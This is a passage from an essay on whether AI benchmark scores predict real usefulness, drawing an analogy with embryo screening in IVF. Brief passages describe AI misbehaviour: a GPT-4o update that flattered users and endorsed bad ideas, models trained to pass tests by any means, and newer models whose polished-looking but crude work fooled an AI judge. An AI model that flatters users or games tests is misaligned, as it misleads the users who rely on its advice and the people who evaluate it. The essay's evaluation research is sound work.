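| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 or more |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

Participants improved on the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. A likely reason is that many participants couldn't tell that the model's version was better than their own, or gave the model less information than Merali did. Indifference to pay is an unlikely reason, because a grade of 5 or more doubled the payment from $15 to $30, and submitting a top model's answer unchanged would usually have earned the bonus.

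The flat trend in assisted grades is uncertain, with a confidence interval running from a loss of 0.33 points to a gain of 0.27 points for each tenfold increase in compute. That interval excludes the 0.51-point gain of the models working alone, but not a gain as large as the translators' 0.25. The experiment therefore shows that grades improved more with compute when models worked alone than when people used them, but it doesn't show that people gain nothing in quality from a stronger model.

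A score measured on the model alone would have predicted quite well how it worked unaided. Whether the company benefited from choosing by that score would depend on how much of the work its staff left to the model. These participants used a plain chat window with little access to other software, so the result may not apply to agents that do most of a job themselves.

### Fable 5 against Opus 4.6

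The most recent trial, a pilot reported in *METR's Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two Anthropic models. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script, which gives an AI model further training, run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

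That is a large difference between models released within months of each other, and it suggests that choosing the stronger model can matter a lot even near the top of the rankings. The design also fixes several faults in METR's earlier experiments. Everyone does the same task, so nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Everyone also gets a capable model, so people have less reason to refuse.

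The figure measures the time needed to reach a given result, not the difference in results at the end. If people with Fable 5 made little further progress after 4.4 hours, both groups would finish with scripts of nearly the same speed. The saving would matter to a team that can stop early and start something else, but hardly at all to one that has the full day anyway.

The task also suits AI unusually well. A script's running time is easy to measure, so the model can try a change, see whether it helped and try again. Unlike the programmers in the 2025 trial, it doesn't need to know a project's unwritten rules. METR's result is evidence about well-defined engineering work with a measurable goal, the kind of work many coding benchmarks also test.

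| Experiment | People and models | Effect of a stronger model on time | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (Merali, 2024) | 300 translators, 13 models | 12.3% less per tenfold compute | 0.25 points higher per tenfold compute |
| Consulting, analysis and management (Merali, 2025) | More than 500 professionals, 13 models | About 6% less per tenfold compute, not significant | No measurable change on writing and analysis tasks |
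| Speeding up a script (METR, 2026) | Pilot, Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | 4.4 hours instead of 8 | Fixed by design |

When a trial randomly assigns people models that clearly differ in ability, it shows what a buyer would gain by moving from the weaker model to the stronger. The stronger model helped translators and helped a lot with the script, but its benefit to consultants was uncertain. These experiments don't test the whole policy of choosing by benchmark score, because none of them lets one group pick models from a leaderboard and another pick as it likes.

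### When the delay is somewhere else

Even a model that makes every programmer faster may not help a company finish more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 718 firms using records of coding, task lists and meetings. They compared changes at firms that had adopted AI with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. The study was not randomised, so firms that adopted early may differ from the others in other ways.

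Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but output rose less. With agents, the delay moved to code review, where a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often ended with a request for revisions.

If coding takes a share $f$ of the time a project needs, and AI makes coding $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

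$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time. Model A doubles coding speed, which makes the whole project run 1.25 times as fast. Model B quadruples coding speed, but the project runs only 1.43 times as fast, so the company delivers just 14% more software than with A. If B also produces so much code that review and other work grow from 60% of the original time to 70%, the company gains nothing by switching from A to B, because the project again runs 1.25 times as fast.

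The benchmark in this example measures coding speed perfectly and would rank the two models correctly. A company in this position should look for a model whose code needs less review, or hire more reviewers, before paying for a higher coding score.

### Reading an AI trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 recommendations for trials of this kind. The most useful one for a reader is to treat a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task, workplace and model, not about AI in general. METR's 2025 finding of a slowdown came from experienced programmers using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on large projects they knew well. People who cite it as proof that AI slows programmers in general ignore those conditions.

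Under the guidelines, researchers should also keep the model version fixed during a trial, check that the control group isn't secretly using AI, and measure an outcome people care about, not just one that is easy to count. New causal claims need a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The confidence interval in METR's first trial corresponds to a P value of about 0.03, which misses that threshold. Merali's 8% a year also misses it, at about 0.04, while the time saving for translators with stronger models meets it, at 0.001. A result that misses the threshold is still evidence, but a company shouldn't reorganise its work because of it.

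Newer versions have overtaken most of the models in these trials, as happened with iDAScore. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) adds that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The trials' percentages go out of date fastest. The ways users and workplaces lose a model's good work probably last longer, though a better model may remove some of those too.

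Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, remind regulators that acting on an accurate forecast isn't necessarily good policy, because people and institutions respond to the policy. For example, an employer might reject applicants because a model predicts they will leave early. Like Freiesleben and Zezulka, they would limit each claim to what the evidence supports, but they put the burden of proof on the institution that uses the system. A company could likewise put the burden of proof on a supplier who claims, based on a benchmark score, that the company's staff will get more done.

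The company can also collect the evidence itself. The interval in METR's first trial implies that, after allowing for how hard the programmers expected each task to be, the time per task had a standard deviation of about 0.62 on a logarithmic scale. To detect a difference $\delta$ on that scale between two models, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of tasks for each model is roughly

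$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.62^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a 10% difference in time, $\delta$ is about 0.105 and $n$ is about 540. At two hours a task, 20 programmers could do all 1,080 tasks in under three weeks of ordinary work, flipping a coin to choose the model for each task. Detecting a 5% difference would take them about three months, and the models' developers may well have replaced both models by then.

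## Benchmarks built around real outcomes, and records from deployed systems

Although nobody can change the link between an embryo's chromosomes and its chance of becoming a baby, people can write better benchmarks. If exam questions are a poor guide to useful work, a developer can take tasks from real jobs, give the model the files and tools a worker would have, and have people in those jobs judge the results. The last step is to check whether models with higher scores also do better in use. Several teams have done most of the first three steps, but few have published that check.

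### Tasks from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to base a benchmark on real work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For the published scores, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with the human one on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

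A model succeeds if the expert thinks its product is at least as good as the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in 2025 with 47.6%, ahead of OpenAI's own models. All the models in that comparison are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of what current ones can do. Two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what a given win rate would be worth to an employer. Suppose a professional asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. If the model takes time $M$, the review takes $R$, the task takes $H$ by hand, and the model beats the human with probability $w$, the expected time is

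$$M + R + (1 - w)H$$

On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. The model ran for only a few minutes, so trying it first saves time if $w$ is above roughly 28%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, and trying it first would have made the work about 15% slower. GPT-5 won 39.0% of the time and would have cut the time by about 11%. Dividing the human's time by GPT-5's running time gives a 90-fold speed-up, but that ratio leaves out $R$ and $w$.

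This is a calculation, and nobody timed professionals working this way. It assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft and that a bad draft is no help at all. A measurement would be worth having, because the programmers in METR's first trial wrongly expected AI to save them time.

The win rate also counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one as the same loss. When experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Most of the rest was usable, or even better than the human's. A hospital would care far more about the catastrophic errors than about a few points of win rate.

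GDPval leaves out much of what makes a job hard. Each request contains the full context, and the tasks don't involve talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing its unwritten rules. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out where to find things. A buyer whose staff write short, vague requests can expect a similar drop.

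### Projects a client would pay for

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a stricter test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers who had already done the work, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators compare the model's files with the freelancer's and decide whether "a reasonable client" would accept them. The evaluators agree with each other more than 94% of the time.

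The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025, the same month as the GDPval paper. Both benchmarks use real work and human judges, but AI looked close to expert level on GDPval and almost useless on the other. The choice of work probably explains most of the difference, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how much of a buyer's own work a model could do.

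Scores have risen very quickly since then. Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The last two differ by about one project, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance in which projects the benchmark includes.

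Some of the earlier rise came from better tools. For the July results, the Center gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. It also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the other models $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Unequal budgets are a fair way to find out what each model can do, but a company that spends $50 per project on every model may see a smaller gap between Fable 5 and the rest.

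The two benchmarks also differ in how success varies with task length. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and got worse as tasks grew longer, but on the RLI their success rate doesn't fall with length. Current models take minutes to finish some coding and digital art tasks that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music. A company therefore can't assume that a model is reliable on a task just because the task is short.

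### When the expert is also a proxy

In medicine, OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) uses written criteria instead of a finished product. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria for judging replies to them, such as whether a reply tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model checks each reply against the criteria and adds up the points. This tests much more of what a patient needs than a multiple-choice exam does, because a reply can lose points for not asking about a symptom the user didn't mention.

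But a physician can approve an answer that doesn't help the patient recover. Kaul and Khurshid point out that if expert opinion defines the right answer, a benchmark can't show that a model is more accurate than the experts. They would also use treatment results from randomised experiments and medical databases. The problem hardly arises for a slide deck, because the main purpose of the work is to win the client's approval. It is serious wherever experts can be confidently wrong, as embryologists and clinics were about the old day-3 test.

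### Realistic benchmarks with different winners

Scores on three more benchmarks made from real work suggest that such benchmarks often rank different models first, which would mean that a benchmark's realism is not enough to show which model is best.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include APEX-Agents, which tests multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe 206 tasks in fields where they think the best models are worth their price, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular work from their employer, the research group Epoch AI, and judged the results by the standard they expect of staff.

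| Benchmark | Leading results |
|---|---|
| RLI, November 2026 (Hinchcliffe) | Fable 5.2 41.3%, Opus 5.5 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% |
| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | Sonnet 5.5 75.5%, Opus 5.5 73.5%, Fable 5.1 68.6% |
| GDPx, November 2026 (Kan and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra first |
| Epoch's own tasks, October 2026 (Hong and colleagues) | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both 65% |

The teams tested different sets of models at different times, and Mercor reports margins of error of about five points either way, so some of this disagreement doesn't reflect real differences between the models. Still, a law firm that relied on the RLI might buy Fable for work that the cheaper Sonnet does at least as well. The overall ranking on a single benchmark can also hide differences between kinds of work. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

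The Epoch result also shows that an average score can be a poor guide to whether work is acceptable. The 65% is the share of points earned, and a research note can earn most of its points and still be unusable because of one invented figure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including those two, met the employee standard. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one small organisation, but that organisation now knows more about which model suits it than it could learn from any public leaderboard.

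In an earlier review, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expected progress on the RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents to go along with real usefulness, although they thought the tasks were too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job. Their expectation seems reasonable, but testing it requires an outcome from outside the benchmarks.

### Two tests of validity

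*One Capability or Many?* (August 2026), the largest statistical study of these "economic" benchmarks, didn't have such an outcome either, but it tested whether they measure anything that ordinary benchmarks miss. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 12 benchmarks. Four are economic: GDPval, two tests of customer-service agents, and a test of work in a computer terminal. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations (each a model at one effort setting) with a score on all 12. Louis Yiven Zhu, who wrote the study, fixed the hypotheses and pass marks in advance.

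The structural test is whether the four economic benchmarks form a group of their own. If doing well at paid work were a separate ability, some models should be good at all four and mediocre at the exams, and a factor analysis should pick up that pattern as a second factor. Zhu kept a factor only if it explained more variation than it would in random numbers. The first factor explained 9.53 benchmarks' worth of variation out of 12. The second explained 0.91, less than the 1.57 or so that random numbers of the same shape reach. Only one factor met the threshold, even after Zhu removed the tendency of newer models to score higher on everything, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate group.

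The predictive test hides one benchmark and forecasts its scores from the other eleven in two ways. One forecast uses a single general index, the average of the eleven scores. The other uses three factors, which can represent a model that is strong in some areas and weak in others. If the three-factor forecast is better, the scores contain information that a single number loses. The three-factor forecast was better for the economic benchmarks, reducing the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations and raising the share of variation explained from 77% to 81%.

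The two results are compatible, because the predictive test can detect smaller patterns than the structural test can. In the predictive test, using three factors improved forecasts of the eight academic benchmarks slightly more than forecasts of the four economic ones, so the extra information isn't specifically about paid work. The difference reversed when Zhu used forecasting methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. Each economic benchmark was also forecast partly from the other three. Zhu didn't hide all four at once, which would have been a better test of whether they add something.

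The 77% is the most useful number for a buyer because it means that a model's average on the other benchmarks already predicts most of its standing on GDPval. Part of the remainder is noise, and part may be real skill at office work, but only results from actual offices could separate the two. The general factor also closely tracks release date, so much of a leaderboard's ranking reflects how new the models are, and it is less helpful for choosing among models released at about the same time.

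Zhu cites a smaller comparison that is more encouraging for people who design benchmarks. Wan and colleagues built tests for particular occupations and found that, in most comparisons, these tests predicted the GDPval scores of ten models at least as well as general benchmarks did. With only ten models, this is weak evidence that matching a benchmark's tasks to the job helps.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

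The best evidence on how benchmark results compare with real users' judgments comes from software. SWE-bench Verified gives a model bug reports from open-source projects and counts each fix it writes as a success if the fix passes the project's automatic tests. In practice, a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, must also read and accept the change.

METR first compared the two standards in August 2025, on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge. METR estimated that a person could fix each passing attempt in under half an hour on average, so those attempts still had some value.

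*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a larger study from 2026, reports a review of 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) by four maintainers from three projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, which METR measured by having them review human changes that the projects had already merged. They rejected about a third of those. The AI systems had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and a second attempt might have fixed many of the faults.

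So a company should not expect to merge 60% of a model's fixes because the model scored 60% on such a benchmark. The benchmark can still identify the better model if maintainers reject half of every model's passing code, since the ranking stays the same. But the ranking could reverse if one developer has trained its model to pass tests by any means and another has trained for readable code. To check whether the ranking holds, a company needs maintainers' verdicts on several current models. A few dozen changes from each would be enough to reveal a large difference.

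### Giving live users one model or another

An online service can go further and run a randomised trial on its own users. In an A/B test, software randomly gives each user version A or version B and records what happens. In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. A staged release is also a randomised trial if the company picks the early users at random and keeps comparing them with the rest.

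The clearest published test of whether offline scores predict such results comes from before the chatbot era. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) looked back at models that Booking.com used for jobs such as recommending hotels. For 23 pairs of models, it compared the newer model's gain in offline accuracy with its gain in business results in an A/B test. The correlation was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27.

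That rules out a strong link among those pairs, but every pair consisted of models good enough to try on customers, and restricting the range this way would weaken almost any correlation. The three give reasons similar to those seen in the iDAScore trial. As models improve, old and new versions agree for more customers, so the change could matter to fewer people. A model can also get better at a stand-in such as clicks without producing more bookings.

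In a more recent case, published in 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor gave its coding agent a tool that searches a codebase by meaning. On the company's own benchmark, answers to questions about code became 12.5% more accurate on average. In an A/B test, the amount of the agent's code that users kept rose by 0.3%, and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. The benchmark correctly predicted an improvement, but it consisted of questions where search matters, and most everyday requests don't need it. This test varied a tool and not the model, but requests that any model can handle would dilute the average benefit of a stronger model in the same way.

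An A/B test can mislead if it records the wrong outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o after offline evaluations looked good and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. The update flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The training had used people's thumbs-up ratings, and people like being agreed with. The randomized test correctly measured whether users were pleased for a few days, but that was a poor proxy for whether the advice was good for them.

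Small companies will find such tests hard to run. Detecting a rise in accepted answers from 60% to 62%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 9,300 requests per model. A large service receives that many in minutes, but a firm with 30 staff could need months. The smaller firm is better off measuring something that differs more between models, such as how long a reviewer spends correcting each answer.

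### What ordinary records can't show

Companies have plenty of records that don't come from any experiment, and it's tempting to use them. Suppose a company offers its staff a strong model and a cheap one, and the log shows that the staff accepted 67% of the strong model's answers and 82% of the cheap one's. The strong model could still be better at everything:

| | Strong model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
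| Easy requests accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Hard requests accepted | 60% | 50% |
| Share of its requests that are hard | 80% | 20% |
| All requests accepted | 67% | 82% |

Staff sent their hard problems to the strong model, much as patients with more embryos chose PGT-A. The company could have corrected for difficulty if it had recorded it for each request, but it can't correct for unrecorded differences.

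Acceptance rates are also easy to raise by making fewer suggestions. Cursor reported in 2025 that a new version of its autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Having fewer bad suggestions to dismiss is a real improvement, but readers could mistake the 28% for a similar rise in the number of suggestions accepted.

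Market records are even less help to a buyer, because they don't show which model to use. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, but clients with big, ambitious projects may simply be the ones who ask for AI. Market records can still show where demand is moving, and they are often the first sign of a rare failure that no trial was large enough to catch.

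### How a good benchmark goes bad

A benchmark that predicts a company's results today can stop predicting them later. The most familiar reason is leakage. Once tasks and answers are on the internet, they get into training data, and a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 partly for this reason, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% when OpenAI tested it on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws might have affected such results and built a new version from June to August 2026. Tasks newer than a model's training data are a good defence against leakage, but later models may be trained on them.

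Leaks may distort models' scores more than their rankings. Zhu mentions a related analysis in which removing the benchmarks flagged for leaks left the order of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But that figure covers a whole market of models, and a leak that helped only one of two close rivals could easily decide which ranked higher.

Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions, and they can choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, documented both practices on the voting site LMArena. It found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would on average be two standard errors too high by chance. The paper also found that training a model on data from the site could roughly double its win rate on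 a test of similar prompts (from 23.5% to 49.9%), and that a few large companies received most of that data.

LMArena disputed some of the figures and defended private testing as open to all developers. New votes after release remove the part of a score that came from luck, provided the company releases the variant it tested. For Llama 4, Meta advertised the score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second, but the downloadable version later ranked around thirtieth. New votes also don't help when voters really do prefer a model that is no better at work.

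A link between score and outcome can break without anyone gaming it, because new models fail in new ways. The Center for AI Safety saw this when it tried to replace the RLI's human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's strictness so that four older models got about the right average, then used it on two newer ones:

| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
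| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The older models' bad work was obviously bad, but the newer models' work often looked professional until someone opened the files. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no textures. Catching that requires skill with 3D software, which the judge also lacks. The judge still ranked the models nearly correctly (a rank correlation of 0.90), so a developer could use it to see whether a new version is better. But it would have badly misled a company that used it to decide whether a model was ready to work without supervision.

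Keeping the tasks secret slows leaks but makes a benchmark harder to audit. The RLI's makers have released only ten of its projects, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page gives its review status as "Not enough info". That result is common. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of the eight benchmarks Epoch reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and couldn't judge four.

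### Checking again for each generation

The remedy is to treat the link between score and outcome as something to re-measure. A company that uses AI heavily could do it like this:

1. Collect a few hundred finished jobs from its own records, including the messy requests and the files that came with them. Keep some out of every test until a new generation of models arrives, and don't send those to any supplier before then.
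2. Write down what counts as acceptable before seeing any model's work, and have staff judge it without knowing which model produced it.
3. Test the candidates with the tools and spending limits that staff will really have.
4. Randomly assign the best two or three to live work, and record acceptance, repair time and any serious error that turns up later.
5. When new models come out, repeat the test with the reserved jobs, retire the ones already used, and compare the new live results with what the scores predicted.

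For the fifth step, the comparison should use differences. If $\Delta S_j$ is the gap in score between two models in live trial $j$ and $\Delta Y_j$ is the gap in results, the company wants to know the slope $\beta$ in

$$\Delta Y_j = \beta\,\Delta S_j + e_j$$

where $e_j$ is whatever the score fails to predict. Medical statisticians check surrogate endpoints in much the same way, by comparing effects across many trials. Suppose that in past trials each ten-point lead on the private benchmark went with four more accepted jobs per hundred. A new model with a five-point lead should then produce about two more. If it produces five fewer, and the trial was large enough to trust, the old slope no longer holds and the company should look at what the new model gets wrong before it believes the next score.

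Booking.com's 23 trials left a wide interval around the slope, and few companies will ever run enough trials to estimate it well. The rest would have to rely on trials pooled across firms, which nobody seems to publish, or accept a rougher check of whether the higher-scoring model won.

Automatic graders are cheaper to recheck. Suppose a judge like the RLI's passes 18% of a new model's 500 jobs. Staff regrade 60 of the passes and accept 20, then regrade 60 of the failures and accept one. The estimated true rate is

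$$0.18 \times \frac{20}{60} + 0.82 \times \frac{1}{60} \approx 7.4\%$$

with a standard error of just under two points. That takes 120 human judgements instead of 500, and it would have exposed the inflated scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in a few days' work.

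## Where the comparison between embryos and AI models holds and where it fails

Anyone who distrusts benchmark scores because of the embryo trials is arguing by analogy. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. An embryo's chromosome count is a plausible guide to its prospects, and it predicts which embryos will fail.
2. Clinics adopted the test widely before anyone had shown that it led to more babies.
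3. Most randomised trials then found no gain in births.
4. Benchmark scores are also plausible, predictive and widely used.
5. So choosing an AI model by its score may not lead to better results.

### Testing the steps

The blind transfers showed that the chromosome count predicts failure in uniformly aneuploid embryos, but it does little to predict the outcome of most mosaic ones. Clinics adopted the test early, and its use is still growing, although Franco and colleagues note that the European fertility society does not recommend it for routine use.

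The trial results also hold, as long as the outcome is births rather than miscarriages. *Cumulative live birth following preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy versus conventional IVF/ICSI*, a study of one clinic's records, found no gain in births per egg collection from testing, even among women with repeated unexplained miscarriages, who might seem the most likely to benefit.

The assumption that people choose AI models by benchmark score is weaker. Developers rely on scores, and OpenAI uses them in decisions about releasing models, but buyers use them less consistently. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, five of whom barely knew that leaderboards existed. Most chose a model by cost, and several tried a few models or copied their colleagues.

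There is also less evidence that benchmark scores predict results in real use. Researchers tested the chromosome count directly against births, but few have made a similar comparison for benchmark scores. If a test failed to produce more babies despite good evidence that it predicts births, a score with weaker evidence deserves at least as much checking.

In its weaker form, the conclusion is that people should check a proxy against the outcome before relying on it. One clear failure of a proxy is enough to support this, and medicine has many. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs given early approval in the United States based on a surrogate endpoint never received full approval after trials of the real outcome.

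The embryo tests failed to add births because day-3 biopsy damaged embryos, clinics discarded usable ones, and most patients could try their remaining embryos anyway. Where those causes are missing, there is no reason to expect the same result, so the trials don't show that benchmark scores are useless for choosing a model. METR's pilot is direct evidence that scores can be useful. People worked much faster with Fable 5 than with the older Opus 4.6, and anyone choosing between those two models by benchmark score would have picked Fable 5.

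### Where the two cases are alike

Both fields replaced a faulty proxy with a more promising one before checking the replacement properly. Clinics moved from the day-3 test to the blastocyst test after a few small, encouraging trials. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to switch from SWE-bench Verified to another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

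Some faults in the older benchmark resemble false rejection. OpenAI asked software engineers to review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Most often, the automatic tests required a detail that was not in the task description, such as a function name, so correct code failed. A broken task does less damage than a wrong result for an embryo, because it usually lowers every model's score and nobody discards a model over one task.

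AI scores can also be inflated by leaving out tasks on which a model produced nothing to score, just as birth rates per transfer are inflated by leaving out treatment cycles that never reach a transfer. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) excluded records in which a model's output was empty or unreadable. This was reasonable because the benchmark tests AI judges, which need an output to judge. But it removed 15.6% of the records for a small model, SmolLM3-3B, and only about 1% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

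Suppose SmolLM3-3B succeeded on 70% of its remaining records and Llama on 65%. Counting the excluded records as failures would lower those rates to 59% and 64%, which puts Llama ahead.

Clinics and companies usually choose from candidates that have already passed an initial screen. Dirican describes a study of 1,952 transfers in which an automatic embryo score became less informative once the clinic had excluded aneuploid embryos. A company that has already ruled out weak and unsuitable models should likewise expect a leaderboard to be less informative.

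People may trust the score too much here. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work with AI at the City of Amsterdam. Even technical staff struggled to say what a score meant for their own projects. They also said that raw scores would lead them to favor the top model, even if another did the job equally well and suited the city better in other ways.

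Finally, the result depends on more than which embryo or model is selected. Dirican argues that the laboratory and the clinician jointly determine whether an IVF cycle succeeds, which limits how much improving the laboratory can help. Similarly, vague requests, missing files or an overloaded code reviewer can cancel out a good model's advantage.

### Where they differ

The most important difference is that a patient can transfer her lower-ranked embryos later, while a company usually sends every request to one model. If the patient eventually uses all her embryos, ranking only changes how soon she has a baby. For the company, ranking can raise the total number of successes. If it handles 100,000 requests a year, a model that succeeds 65% of the time gives it 5,000 more successes than one that succeeds 60% of the time. A predictive score is therefore much more valuable for choosing AI models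 than for choosing embryos, but a misleading score also does more harm, because a poor choice affects every user.

A company could recreate the patient's situation by passing each failed request to a second model. If the two models fail independently, the share of requests that at least one of them gets right is

$$1 - (0.35 \times 0.40) = 86\%$$

whichever goes first. The order then affects only cost and delay.

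But this works only if someone notices the failures. A negative pregnancy test is hard to miss, but people can mistake an AI model's wrong answer for a right one. *GAUGE* (2026) found that the AI had failed the task in 57.5% of the customer-service conversations that a panel of three people rated as satisfactory. The failure rate across all the conversations was about the same, so the ratings carried almost no information about success. So choosing the right model first matters most where failures are hard to see.

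A company can also try a rejected model later, which is impossible with a discarded embryo. This makes it safer to choose by an imperfect score, but only if the company does try the models it rejected. The researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* tended to keep using the same model across projects once they had found one that satisfied them. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but a company that is counting on being able to switch should set a date for its next comparison.

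Models are far easier to test than embryos. An embryologist takes one small sample from each embryo, while a developer can run every candidate model on the same thousands of tasks. This removes most of the chance error from the scores, which strengthens the case for choosing by score, but it doesn't correct a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example from past experiments in which the news site Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings were precise, but across 183 headline changes they explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. This is unsurprising, because a headline can attract clicks by withholding information.

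Models may also differ more than sibling embryos do, which would make choosing well more valuable. Models as a whole differ a great deal, but so do an aneuploid embryo and its euploid sibling. The differences are much smaller among leading models or among euploid embryos, which is another reason to use scores to make a shortlist rather than to pick the winner.

The last difference is that developers can train a model for a benchmark, or include its answers in the training data by accident, whereas embryos can't adapt to a test. A chromosome count should therefore predict failure just as well in ten years. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which included it. Broken tasks can therefore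 distort a ranking after all, by raising the scores of models that were trained on the answers.

### Two models with close scores

Suppose a company is choosing between two models to answer customer requests, and their scores differ by two points on a benchmark with a few thousand questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, a gap of that size is often within the noise. The company randomly assigns each incoming request to one of the models and counts how many each resolves.

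Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a general formula for comparing two groups. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of requests needed for each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

As before, the 1.96 and 0.84 stand for a two-sided significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the models resolve 60% and 70% of requests, the company needs

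$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.21)}{0.10^2} \approx 350$$

requests for each. If they resolve 60% and 65%, it needs about 1,470 for each, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

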